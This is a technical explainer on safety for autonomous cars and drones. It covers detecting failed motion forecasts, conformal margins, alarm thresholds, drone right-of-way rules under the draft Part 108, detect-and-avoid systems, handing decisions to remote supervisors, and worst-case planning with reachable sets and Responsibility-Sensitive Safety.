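On familiar data, the learned predictor had errors of 0.36 to 0.53 meters, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 meters for the other predictor. The ensemble was the weakest switching rule in all three tests because its members often made the same mistake. The classifier did well by learning signs of a bad forecast, such as a path that leaves the road or runs a stop sign. Watching for 30 steps identified every bad forecast, but by then the forecast period was over. After 5 steps, the same rule was right only 52% to 75% of the time on familiar data.

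These predictors were simple even in 2021, so the sizes of their errors are a poor guide to current software, but the reasons they failed are more relevant. On the example street, watching is the only one of the four rules likely to detect the failed prediction when the woman turns back. Because the street is ordinary and she seems likely to keep walking, the copies in an ensemble would probably all predict that she will. Sun and colleagues recommend watching as a backstop alongside faster methods.

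*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, April 2026) describes a method that shortens the wait to detect a failed prediction by testing the predictor on movement that has already happened. The method leaves the original predictor unchanged and trains an extra output stage for it, which takes the first half of a person's or vehicle's recorded path and forecasts the second half. Since the second half is already known, the software can calculate the forecast's error at once. It then calculates the gradient of the error, which measures how much the error would change if the network's internal values changed. A large gradient suggests that the network would have to change a lot to fit this path.

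AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. On recorded driving that included new cities and new weather, the gradient reached an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The size of the error alone reached only 51%, so nearly all the useful information was in the gradient.

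The method did much better in a driving simulator. One second before a collision at an intersection, the score distinguished crashes from safe drives with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 64% to 68% for three alternatives. The calculation took 3 to 4 milliseconds. But the simulated road users were programs, and half the test drives ended in a crash. Crashes on real roads are so rare that even a small false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

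Using another set of recordings, De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and tested whether the method detected them. It scored 70% to 79%, but a worse problem was that the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. The researchers suspect that training had not converged properly on so little data. A car can't use a fixed threshold when it is unclear whether gradients above or below it indicate an unfamiliar case.

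*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests how badly stronger predictors degrade in unfamiliar scenes. It divides about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo in several ways. An even, random division serves as a control. Three other divisions each hold back a particular kind of scene for testing, and five predictors, one of them deliberately basic, were trained on the rest. The main measure here is the final position error of the best of six predicted paths.

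With the random division, the average error rose by less than 1% on the test scenes. It rose by 13% on unfamiliar road layouts and by 11% on the scenes with the most safety-relevant interactions. The researchers also deleted the irrelevant road users from the scenes that had the most of them. This should not have affected the prediction, but the error was 21% higher than on scenes like those used in training. Part of the rise may have come from the scenes themselves.

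The benchmark doesn't test detectors, but it does show that forecasts can become more dangerous without becoming much less accurate on average. For Wayformer, the predictor with the smallest position errors, the final error on the safety-relevant scenes rose from 2.11 to 2.36 meters. A monitor that tracks average error could easily miss that 25-centimeter increase. Meanwhile, the share of scenes in which a predicted path ran into another road user's actual path rose by 27%. A monitor would therefore do better to weight errors by their effect on safety.

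### Bounds from past errors

A planner can put a margin around a forecast instead of waiting for it to fail. Conformal prediction sets the size of that margin from past errors, without assuming they follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

Suppose the software has 99 earlier forecasts of where a pedestrian would be one second later, along with the error of each. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is 0.8 meters. It then draws a circle of radius 0.8 meters around its next forecast. The pedestrian has a 90% chance of ending up inside the circle.

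The new error and the 99 old ones can be ranked from smallest to largest. If the new pedestrian is the same kind of case as the old ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 lowest, which would put it within 0.8 meters. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, though the circle will be larger.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the new case resembles the old ones. If the 99 errors came from commuters walking steadily to a station, and the car is now outside a school at the end of the day, the new error is more likely to rank among the largest. If, say, 30% of the children move more than 0.8 meters from their forecast positions, the circle will contain only 70% of them, and the original calculation can't detect this.

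Even without such a change, the 90% is an average over everyone. If nine in ten pedestrians walk steadily and the circle contains 95% of them, while the rest turn or stop abruptly and the circle contains only 45% of them, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Yet the circle misses 55% of the abrupt movers, who most need the safety margin.

Adaptive versions change the margin as errors come in. As *CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robots moving through crowds, explains, the standard method is not designed to follow errors that change over time, whereas adaptive ones keep updating their thresholds. A simple rule shows how this works. After every miss the software widens the radius by 9 centimeters, and after every success it narrows it by 1. If $M$ of $T$ forecasts miss, the net change in centimeters is

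$$9M - (T - M) = 10M - T$$

If the radius always stays between 0 and 3 meters, its net change can't exceed 3 meters. There can then be at most 130 misses in 1,000 forecasts, and the miss rate approaches 10% as the number of forecasts grows, however people behave. *CoCoNav* uses a more complex update and obtains a similar long-run bound under its own conditions.

This restores only the average miss rate, so all 100 expected misses in 1,000 forecasts could come from people who step into the road. The rule also widens the circle only after a miss, which is too late to protect the first child outside the school. Steady widening is still a useful alarm, because a radius that has grown from 0.8 to 2 meters shows that people are no longer behaving as they did in the calibration data.

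### Why one in a hundred million is out of reach

A 90% margin is far too weak to ensure safety by itself. Even if a margin failed only once in 1,000 ten-second periods, a car would have a failure about every three hours. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick argue for a failure probability below one in a hundred million, or about one failure in 32 years of nonstop driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving around the clock would still have one roughly every four days. The published methods the paper surveyed had aimed no lower than one in 1,000.

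One study tested common ways of modeling uncertainty on recordings of German highway traffic and made the task unrealistically easy. The models were given the lane each driver was heading for, and their predictions had to hold for only two seconds. The test drivers were in situations covered by the training data, so there was no distribution shift. Bell curves were roughly accurate down to failure probabilities of about 1%. Below that, their estimates of how often drivers would leave the margin around the predicted path became increasingly inaccurate, and combining up to four curves didn't help.

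A bell curve can badly underestimate the chance of a rare swerve because ordinary behavior determines its shape. Suppose most drivers' sideways drift has a standard deviation of 20 centimeters. The curve then gives a drift of a meter or more a probability of about one in 1.7 million. If one driver in 10,000 swerves that far because of a phone or a wasp, the true probability is about 170 times higher, but so few swerves barely change the fitted curve. Widening the margin can leave other cars little room to drive alongside. In one example from the highway data, a margin of five standard deviations extended into the neighboring lanes.

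Conformal prediction and other methods that assume no particular shape for the distribution of errors need too much data to bound very rare failures. With 99 past errors, the bound with the highest confidence is the largest of them, and it holds with a probability of 99%. A bound that fails once in a hundred million needs at least 99,999,999 past errors from comparable situations. Cheng and colleagues found that the data needed grew in inverse proportion to the failure probability, and projected a need for trillions of kilometers of driving. People in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometers in 2018, and Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 0.3 billion (200 million miles). The projection extends a straight line far beyond the data, but a mathematical lower bound on the number of examples needed for learning supports the same trend.

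Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If a lidar and a camera each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and for unrelated reasons, both will miss it once in 100 million times. Two predictors of the same driver don't offer this protection, because a sudden swerve is likely to make both wrong.

The target treats every failed margin as a failure of safety, which is too strict. A person can leave the predicted area without being hit. If the car notices and avoids a collision in 999 of every 1,000 such cases, a margin that fails once in 100,000 periods gives the same collision rate as one that fails once in a hundred million with no backup. The first margin is still hard to learn, but it needs a thousandth of the data. How much a car can rely on this backup depends on how soon it notices that the person has left the predicted area.

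### Late alarms and false alarms

Return to the monitor that sorts movements into surprising and ordinary, with surprising ones at 10% when the predictor works and 80% after it fails. A simple rule raises the alarm after a set number of surprising updates in a row. At ten updates a second, and treating updates as independent, the rule performs as follows for one person:

| Surprising updates in a row | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real failure | Distance traveled at 25 mph |
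|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 3 meters |
| 3 | 1.9 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 5 meters |
| 4 | 19 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 8 meters |
| 5 | 3.1 hours | 1.0 seconds | 11 meters |
| 6 | 31 hours | 1.4 seconds | 16 meters |

Requiring one more surprising update in a row before raising an alarm makes false alarms about ten times rarer but delays the alarm by a few tenths of a second. A car watching 20 people at once would still have a false alarm every nine minutes if it required five in a row, and every hour and a half if it required six. Real movements produce surprises in clusters, so false alarms would be more frequent than the table shows. The car on the example street had 1.9 seconds before it had to brake, and waiting for six updates would use up most of that time on average.

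Guo and Su report a similar trade-off in simulated sequences of prediction errors. When traffic switched realistically between easy and difficult stretches, their adaptive CUSUM took an average of 11.2 steps to detect a failure and gave a false alarm about every 2,200 steps. The version with a single threshold took 18.7 steps and gave a false alarm about every 1,200. At ten steps a second, the adaptive version would take 1.1 seconds to detect a failure and give a false alarm about every four minutes. In a separate test, the delay rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4 when the monitor had no description of what errors would look like after a failure, as is usual on the road. Guo and Su created the failures by altering recorded paths, so real changes of mind may be easier or harder to detect.

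An aircraft travels much farther during the same delay. In the earlier head-on example, the gap closes by 154 meters each second. If the ownship detects the intruder 5 kilometers away, it has 32 seconds and can wait for stronger evidence, but it doesn't have time to wait if the intruder turns toward it in the last ten seconds. Navarro and colleagues suggest extending their benchmark to aviation, where time of day and weather could be further kinds of shift.

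The right threshold also depends on what the alarm sets off. An alarm every few minutes is acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator, but not if it brakes hard on a busy road. To guard against false alarms, Uber's car in Tempe waited one second before responding, and in that second it covered 19 of the last 23 meters before the crash.

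## When should the machine give way or hand the decision to a person?

A car that gives way after a false alarm loses only a few seconds, so it can yield on fairly weak evidence. On a city street, it can usually yield first and ask a human supervisor afterward. An aircraft has to work out who should yield and which way to turn, and it keeps moving while a supervisor decides.

### Who gives way in the air

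Two converging aircraft both have to keep flying, so their pilots need a rule that lets each predict what the other will do.

In the United States that rule is 14 CFR 91.113, which mostly gives priority to the less maneuverable aircraft. An aircraft in distress has priority over all others. A balloon, which can't steer, has priority over every other category, and a glider has priority over an airplane. When two airplanes converge at about the same height, the one on the other's right has priority. If they meet head-on, both turn right. The rule also requires every pilot, including one with priority, to see and avoid other aircraft.

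Small drones have a simpler duty. Under 14 CFR 107.37, a drone weighing less than 55 pounds must yield to all other aircraft, so its operator doesn't have to work out who has priority. The operator normally has to keep the drone in sight, and so can look for approaching aircraft, but still has to notice them and decide how much room to leave.

### From a pilot's judgment to a measured volume

Both rules forbid the yielding aircraft to pass over, under or ahead of the other unless it is "well clear", but neither gives a distance. Pilots judge it by eye. An uncrewed aircraft's detect and avoid (DAA) software needs numbers. RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aviation equipment, supplied them in 2017 in DO-365.

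Chen, Gill and colleagues, in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, set out its three thresholds. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if their altitudes differ by less than 450 feet, their present courses would bring them within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally, and a measure of the time left is below 35 seconds. That measure is

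$$\tau_{mod} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c}$$

where $r$ is the horizontal distance between them, $c$ is the speed at which it is shrinking, and $D$ is 4,000 feet. Inside 4,000 feet, $\tau_{mod}$ counts as zero. The time threshold stretches the protected volume when aircraft approach quickly. In the earlier head-on example, with a closing speed of 300 knots, the aircraft stop being well clear when they are 5.7 kilometers apart. If one is catching up with the other at 20 knots, the distance is 1.4 kilometers.

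RTCA made the volume this large because of TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on airliners. A drone that passed a little closer could set off a TCAS instruction for the airliner's pilots to maneuver, even with no real danger of collision. But TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a transponder, the radio that replies to radar, so encounters with such aircraft don't need the extra room.

Chen and colleagues tested four smaller volumes in simulations of a million encounters for each of two classes of drone. For the smaller drones, the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) did not differ significantly between the four, and the full DO-365 volume was no safer. The simulated sensors for these drones were perfect, which makes every volume look safer than it would with imperfect sensors. The researchers preferred a volume with no time threshold because of its alerting behavior, and RTCA later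 adopted it for aircraft without transponders. ASTM International, another standards body, defines a smaller volume for small drones in its standard F3442.

| Definition | Horizontal | Vertical | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-365, intruder with a transponder | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| DO-365, intruder without one | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | None |
| ASTM F3442, small drones | 2,000 feet | 250 feet | None |
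| NMAC | 500 feet | 100 feet | None |

The gap between the well clear volumes and the NMAC volume leaves room for two functions. The first keeps the aircraft well clear with fairly gentle maneuvers, and a remote pilot usually decides on them. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, software called DAIDALUS gave a "corrective" alert when it predicted a loss of well clear with enough time left to consult air traffic control. A "warning" alert meant the pilot should maneuver at once, without asking air traffic control first. The software widened the horizontal threshold by a factor of 1.52, partly in case the intruder turned unexpectedly.

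If that fails, the collision avoidance function issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction such as "climb". The two aircraft can then exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends. Current standards provide no such coordination for staying well clear, so at that earlier stage each aircraft has to predict what the other will do.

### Priority for aircraft that broadcast

Delivery companies want to fly drones far beyond their operators' sight, where nobody on the ground can look out for other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for these flights. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, and mostly keep them below 400 feet.

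The draft would reverse the usual duty to yield. AOPA (2025), the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the proposed wording, under which a Part 108 drone "has the right-of-way over other aircraft in flight unless" an exception applies. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the draft for comment, confirms this and lists four exceptions. The drone must yield if the crewed aircraft:

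- is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, which sends out an aircraft's satellite-derived location, or through an approved alternative device;
- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled areas around busy airports;
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- is over an area in the highest of the draft's population density categories.

The draft would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of such an aircraft would have to find the drone and avoid it. In "shielded areas" close to structures, drones would have priority even over aircraft that broadcast, according to AOPA's reading.

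Drone companies argue that broadcasting is the cheapest reliable way for their aircraft to find others. Some commenters told the FAA that sensors for detecting silent aircraft are too expensive and that nobody has adequately proved that they improve safety. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade group, called technology derived from ADS-B "the most mature, interoperable, and immediately deployable baseline", according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*. Not every company wants to rely on broadcasts alone. Amazon Prime Air reported that its drones had detected and avoided crewed aircraft in service, and it argued for several layers of protection because equipment can fail.

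AOPA's main objection is that the draft gives priority to drones, the more maneuverable aircraft, since many can stop and hover. It also cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modeled the probability that pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports would see a small drone. It was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like the ones hobbyists fly. At least 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system and can't carry ADS-B Out, and signals can be unreliable at low altitude. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the draft would also bar Part 108 drones from transmitting on ADS-B Out. Pilots therefore couldn't rely on an ADS-B traffic display to find these drones.

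Helicopter operators dispute the idea that shielded areas are nearly empty. VAI's *Part 108*, from the trade group Vertical Aviation International, reports that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures. NBAA, which represents business aviation, suggests that if every aircraft shared its position, drones could avoid them and the right-of-way rules would not need to change. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost to pilots.

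The crewed-aviation groups have the stronger argument on safety. The draft requires the pilot to yield, but the pilot will probably not see the drone, and the drone may be unable to detect that the pilot has failed to yield. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 drones are on course to hit crewed aircraft, half of which broadcast, and that the drones avoid every aircraft that does. If the other 50 pilots see one drone in ten in time, 45 collisions remain. A sensor on the drone that detected half of the aircraft that don't broadcast would cut that to about 22.

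More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the FAA's draft Part 108 rule discussed right of way. The FAA sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026. Congress had set a deadline of December 7, but *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the review was still going on the next day. The final rule may therefore differ from the draft on who has to yield.

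### Which way to turn

A drone that has to yield still needs to choose a direction. If an intruder is crossing from the right, the drone can turn left, away from it, or turn right and pass behind it. Turning away increases the distance at first, but if the drone's destination is on the other side of the intruder's path, the drone will eventually have to cross that path. The better choice depends on where both aircraft are headed.

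Current detect-and-avoid standards don't use aircraft's planned routes. One such standard, ACAS Xu, developed in an FAA-sponsored program, works from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and assumes that the intruder will hold its course. To help the remote pilot stay well clear, it shows bands of headings to avoid and updates them every second. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) compares ACAS Xu with a system that also uses each aircraft's planned route.

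When NLR's system predicts a conflict, the aircraft share their routes and one computer plans for all of them. It builds each possible route from 10-second steps, and at each step the aircraft can fly straight or turn 20 degrees left or right. A search method called A* looks for the cheapest route by ranking partial routes according to

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the cost of the route as far as point $n$, and $h(n)$ is the lowest possible cost of flying from there to the destination. Each step adds 1, plus a penalty for being close to the other aircraft's planned position at that moment. The penalty is 3 if the planned positions coincide and falls toward zero along a bell curve as the distance between them grows. The planner will therefore take a detour of a few steps to avoid a close pass. It plans the route of the aircraft on the right last, so that the other aircraft does most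 of the avoiding, as the right-of-way rule requires.

In one simulated encounter, two drones flew at 120 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, and only one had a detect-and-avoid (DAA) system. With ACAS Xu, the simulated pilot turned left to avoid the bands and turned back toward the original course when they cleared, but then the bands reappeared. The drone never got past the other one, and its detour had reached 15.5 kilometers by the end of the run. With NLR's system, the drone turned right, passed more than 2 kilometers behind the other one, and flew 1.8 kilometers extra.

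Stroeve and Kroon ran eight such encounters thousands of times with varying sensor errors and pilot delays. With ACAS Xu, the aircraft failed to stay well clear of each other in 24.65% of runs and came within near mid-air collision (NMAC) distance in 0.15%. Neither happened with NLR's system. The average detour was 8.5 kilometers with ACAS Xu and 0.9 kilometers with the planned routes.

Timing may explain part of the difference, because NLR's system began to act about 190 seconds before the potential collision and ACAS Xu about 100 seconds before. The eight encounters were also ones that ACAS Xu handles badly, and its simulated pilot followed the bands mechanically. In earlier experiments with human pilots, nobody got stuck this way, though some lost well clear by returning to their route too soon.

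A more serious limitation for unpredictable encounters is that every simulated intruder followed its planned route. NLR's system checks each aircraft's position and heading against its route and plans again if either is too far off. But in these simulations, only sensor errors and slow responses could trigger this simple check, not a pilot changing their mind. A Cessna pilot on a sightseeing flight may have no planned route to share, so the drone would have to infer one from the aircraft's movement.

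In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed nine professional remote pilots videos of both displays. Eight preferred the suggested route over the bands, and one had no preference. They also rated it higher for trust and competence. The pilots only watched videos, so the study can't show whether they would respond faster or make better choices with the suggested route when flying.

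### How long a remote pilot takes

Asking a human supervisor takes time. In experiments with an early version of ACAS Xu, remote pilots took an average of about 17 seconds to respond to guidance on staying well clear, including the time to coordinate with air traffic control. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the modeled pilot takes an average of 5 seconds to understand an alert and form a plan, 11 to get approval from air traffic control, and 3 to enter the command and send it to the aircraft. The total is 19 seconds, or 8 if the alert is urgent enough to skip the approval.

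Delays of this size can matter a lot. The table shows the share of Stroeve and Kroon's ACAS Xu runs with sensor errors in which the aircraft failed to stay well clear of each other.

| Delay before the aircraft responds | One aircraft has ACAS Xu | Both have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (automatic) | 27% | 14% |
| 4 seconds (quick remote pilot) | 29% | 15% |
| 12 seconds (slow remote pilot) | 51% | 38% |

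A quick pilot did almost as well as the automatic response, while a slow one did much worse. With NLR's system, the rate stayed at zero for all three delays, probably because the system started earlier and rarely changed its advice. A slow pilot has trouble keeping up with changing advice. In some of Chen and colleagues' simulated near collisions, the intruder maneuvered close to the drone and the software reversed its recommended turn several times. By the time the model pilot had carried out one instruction, the software was recommending another.

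The head-on example allows a rough estimate of how much warning a human needs. Suppose the 100-knot ownship avoids the intruder by turning at 3 degrees per second, up to 45 degrees, while the 200-knot intruder holds its course and height. To stay well clear under the full DO-365 definition, it must start turning about 46 seconds before the collision would happen. With the 2,200-foot definition it can wait until about 25 seconds before, and to miss by only 500 feet, until about 11 seconds before. Adding the response times gives the latest moment for an alert, and the distance between the aircraft at that moment:

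| Goal | Automatic (1 second) | Remote pilot alone (8 seconds) | Remote pilot and air traffic control (19 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well clear, full DO-365 | 47 seconds, 7.3 km | 54 seconds, 8.3 km | 65 seconds, 10.0 km |
| Well clear, 2,200 feet | 26 seconds, 4.0 km | 33 seconds, 5.1 km | 44 seconds, 6.8 km |
| Miss by 500 feet | 12 seconds, 1.9 km | 19 seconds, 2.9 km | 30 seconds, 4.6 km |

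In the NLR encounters, ACAS Xu gave guidance about 100 seconds before the potential collision, which would leave enough time for a human in every row. Detecting the intruder that early is difficult. Chen and colleagues also simulated small drones whose sensors reached only 2, 3 or 4 nautical miles. In this example, 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometers) is barely enough for an automatic turn under the full definition, though it leaves time to consult air traffic control under the 2,200-foot definition. Many small drones can turn faster and so need less warning.

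These times apply only if the intruder flies predictably. If an intruder that would have passed safely turns toward the drone 20 seconds before a collision, a remote pilot acting alone has about one second to spare if the aircraft are to miss by 500 feet. The response times are also averages, so about half of real responses could take longer.

### What a supervisor can decide

A machine can hand over a decision if the answer will arrive before its own last chance to act. Let $t_c$ be the time until a collision, $t_h$ the human's response time, and $t_m$ the time the avoiding maneuver needs. The machine can wait for a human only if

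$$t_c > t_h + t_m$$

A driverless car can satisfy this condition by stopping, because a stationary car usually has plenty of time, but it can't while it is still moving toward someone. It has to brake for the woman in the middle of the example street without help. If a remote assistant needed the same 8 seconds as a remote pilot acting alone, a car traveling at 25 mph would cover 90 meters before the answer took effect, three times its distance from her.

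Once the car has stopped, the assistant may be able to interpret behavior that the software can't. For example, an assistant watching the video could recognize at once that the woman is waving the car through, even if the software gave her gesture little weight. An 8-second wait for help then delays the car by only 8 seconds. Remote help is also valuable after a collision like Cruise's. A human who looked at the camera images or spoke to a witness might have found out where the victim was, but only if the car had stayed still while it waited.

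The supervisor of a fixed-wing aircraft has to decide earlier. A remote pilot has time to reroute a drone around an airfield where several light aircraft are circling, or to bring it home when the weather worsens. A multirotor can sometimes hover while it waits for an answer. The aircraft needs to make the final turn or climb automatically whenever the warning is shorter than the times in the table.

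The supervisor also needs to be qualified to make the decision. Under the draft Part 108, neither the operations supervisor nor the flight coordinator overseeing each flight would need an FAA pilot certificate. People without one may be able to decide whether to launch or turn back, but choosing a maneuver is harder. In the ACAS Xu experiments, even remote pilots failed to stay well clear of other aircraft because they chose poor maneuvers or spent too long talking to air traffic control.

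The machine needs a default action in case the person answers late or the radio link fails. Some uncrewed aircraft can carry out a resolution advisory (RA) automatically if the remote pilot doesn't respond. A drone that detects the 200-knot intruder at 8 kilometers has 52 seconds before they would collide. Under the full DO-365 definition, it can wait only 6 seconds for a human before it must turn, which is less than the average pilot needs. Under the 2,200-foot definition, it can wait 27 seconds, and its software can prepare the turn in the meantime.

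## Should it plan for the worst the other person could do?

When there is no time to ask a human, the software has to act without knowing what the other party will do next. One option is to work out everywhere that party could be, however unlikely, and avoid all of those places.

### Everywhere the other party could be

Another party's reachable set is every position it could occupy by a given time, under stated limits on its motion. The simplest limit is a top speed. A pedestrian who can't exceed 1.8 meters per second must be within 1.8 meters of their starting point after one second and within 5.4 meters after three, so the area to avoid grows from about 10 to 92 square meters.

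Another moving car can't change direction instantly, so the software assumes a limit on its acceleration. If the acceleration never exceeds $a$ in any direction, then after $t$ seconds the car is within $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ of where its present velocity would have taken it. At 8 meters per second squared, that distance is 4 meters after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. Looking twice as far ahead quadruples the distance, which makes the area where the car could be 16 times larger.

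Such a set soon becomes wider than the road, so planners trim it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) calculates a second set of everywhere a vehicle could reach by following its lane within limits on speed and engine power. The true position must lie in both sets, so the planner only has to avoid their overlap. The same calculation works for road users that the sensors can't detect. The software places a hypothetical vehicle at the edge of the sensors' view, gives it a range of possible speeds, and calculates how far it could get.

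Planners can also remove illegal movements from the set of movements they consider possible for another driver. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does this for a car on a road with a no-passing sign. The smaller set still contains everything the driver could legally do, and it leaves the automated car more room to find a safe path.

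A plan that stays clear of these sets at every moment can't lead to a collision if everyone stays within the limits. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses such sets to check driving decisions made by a language model, limits its guarantee to behavior consistent with the assumed traffic rules and models. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that these methods ignore behavior for which only the other party would be to blame, and that the guarantee covers only the next one or two seconds. The driver who hit Cruise's vehicle in 2022 was speeding and went straight from a right-turn lane. Software could drop the speed limit from its assumptions after measuring the car at 40 mph, but a set restricted to legal turns would still have excluded the path the car took.

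The limits can matter more than the method. Suppose a pedestrian is standing a distance $y$ from a car's path and can move at up to $s$. The car, with speed $v$ and braking $b$, has a way out if it can stop before it reaches the pedestrian, or if its front will get past before the pedestrian could reach its path. At least one of these is always true if the stopping distance, $v^2/2b$, is no longer than the distance the car covers in the time the pedestrian needs, $vy/s$. That gives

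$$v \le \frac{2by}{s}$$

The table applies this to a pedestrian 2 meters from the path of a car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared. The pedestrian speeds are maximums from a literature review summarized by IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes technical standards.

| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | Time to reach the car's path | Fastest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
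| 1.8 m/s (walking, in a laboratory) | 1.1 seconds | 35 mph |
| 4.6 m/s (jaywalker at an intersection) | 0.4 seconds | 14 mph |
| 12.4 m/s (running) | 0.2 seconds | 5 mph |

These speeds are rough, because the calculation leaves out the car's reaction time and lets the pedestrian reach top speed instantly. Even so, a car that planned for any pedestrian to sprint into the road would have to drive very slowly past everyone standing at a curb.

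### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) bases its limits on what a careful driver owes to others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They concede that no car can rule out every crash. For example, a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

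The model is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns five rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

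Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They estimated that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again.

For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front brakes as hard as it is assumed to be able to. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is

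$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, $b_{\text{own}}$ is the least it will then brake, and $b_{\text{lead}}$ is the most the front car will brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

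If the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must make a "proper response": after the response time, it brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof assumes that the car starts out safe and shows that each time the gap becomes too small, the proper response gets the car to another safe moment without a collision. With several cars nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proved that it prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

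Two cars are traveling one behind the other at 20 meters per second (45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 meters per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4. The front car can brake at 8. The rear car may travel 10.25 meters and reach 21 meters per second before it brakes, and then need another 55.1 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25 meters, so the safe gap is 40.4 meters. If the rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 22.0 meters.

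The next table varies the two braking figures. Its last column shows how many cars an hour could use one lane if each were 5 meters long and kept exactly the safe gap.

| Own braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 6 | 10 | 27 m | 2,250 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 4 | 10 | 45 m | 1,430 |
| 4 | Stops instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |

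The formula is equally valid in every row, but whether the gap prevents a crash depends on how accurate the braking figures are. Suppose a car keeps the 22-meter gap because its software assumes braking of 6 meters per second squared, but the road is wet and the tires allow only 4. If the front car brakes at 8, the rear car could hit it at 12 meters per second, or 27 mph, despite having followed the rule exactly. The larger gap of 40 meters would have prevented that crash, but not one in which the front car hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly. The rear car could then still be going 32 mph when it reached the front car.

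Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a higher limit on the front car's braking covers more of what could really happen but makes the automated car more defensive. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, which would rule out normal traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values, since these determine what every driver, human or automated, may assume about the others.

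### Who decides what is foreseeable?

IEEE has tried to standardize the assumptions that safety models make about other road users. Its standard 2846, published in April 2022, covers "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard describes common situations, such as driving behind another vehicle or approaching an intersection with a blocked view. For each, it lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume limits. For example, the model must assume a maximum for how hard the car ahead will brake. The intersection situations include road users who ignore a signal.

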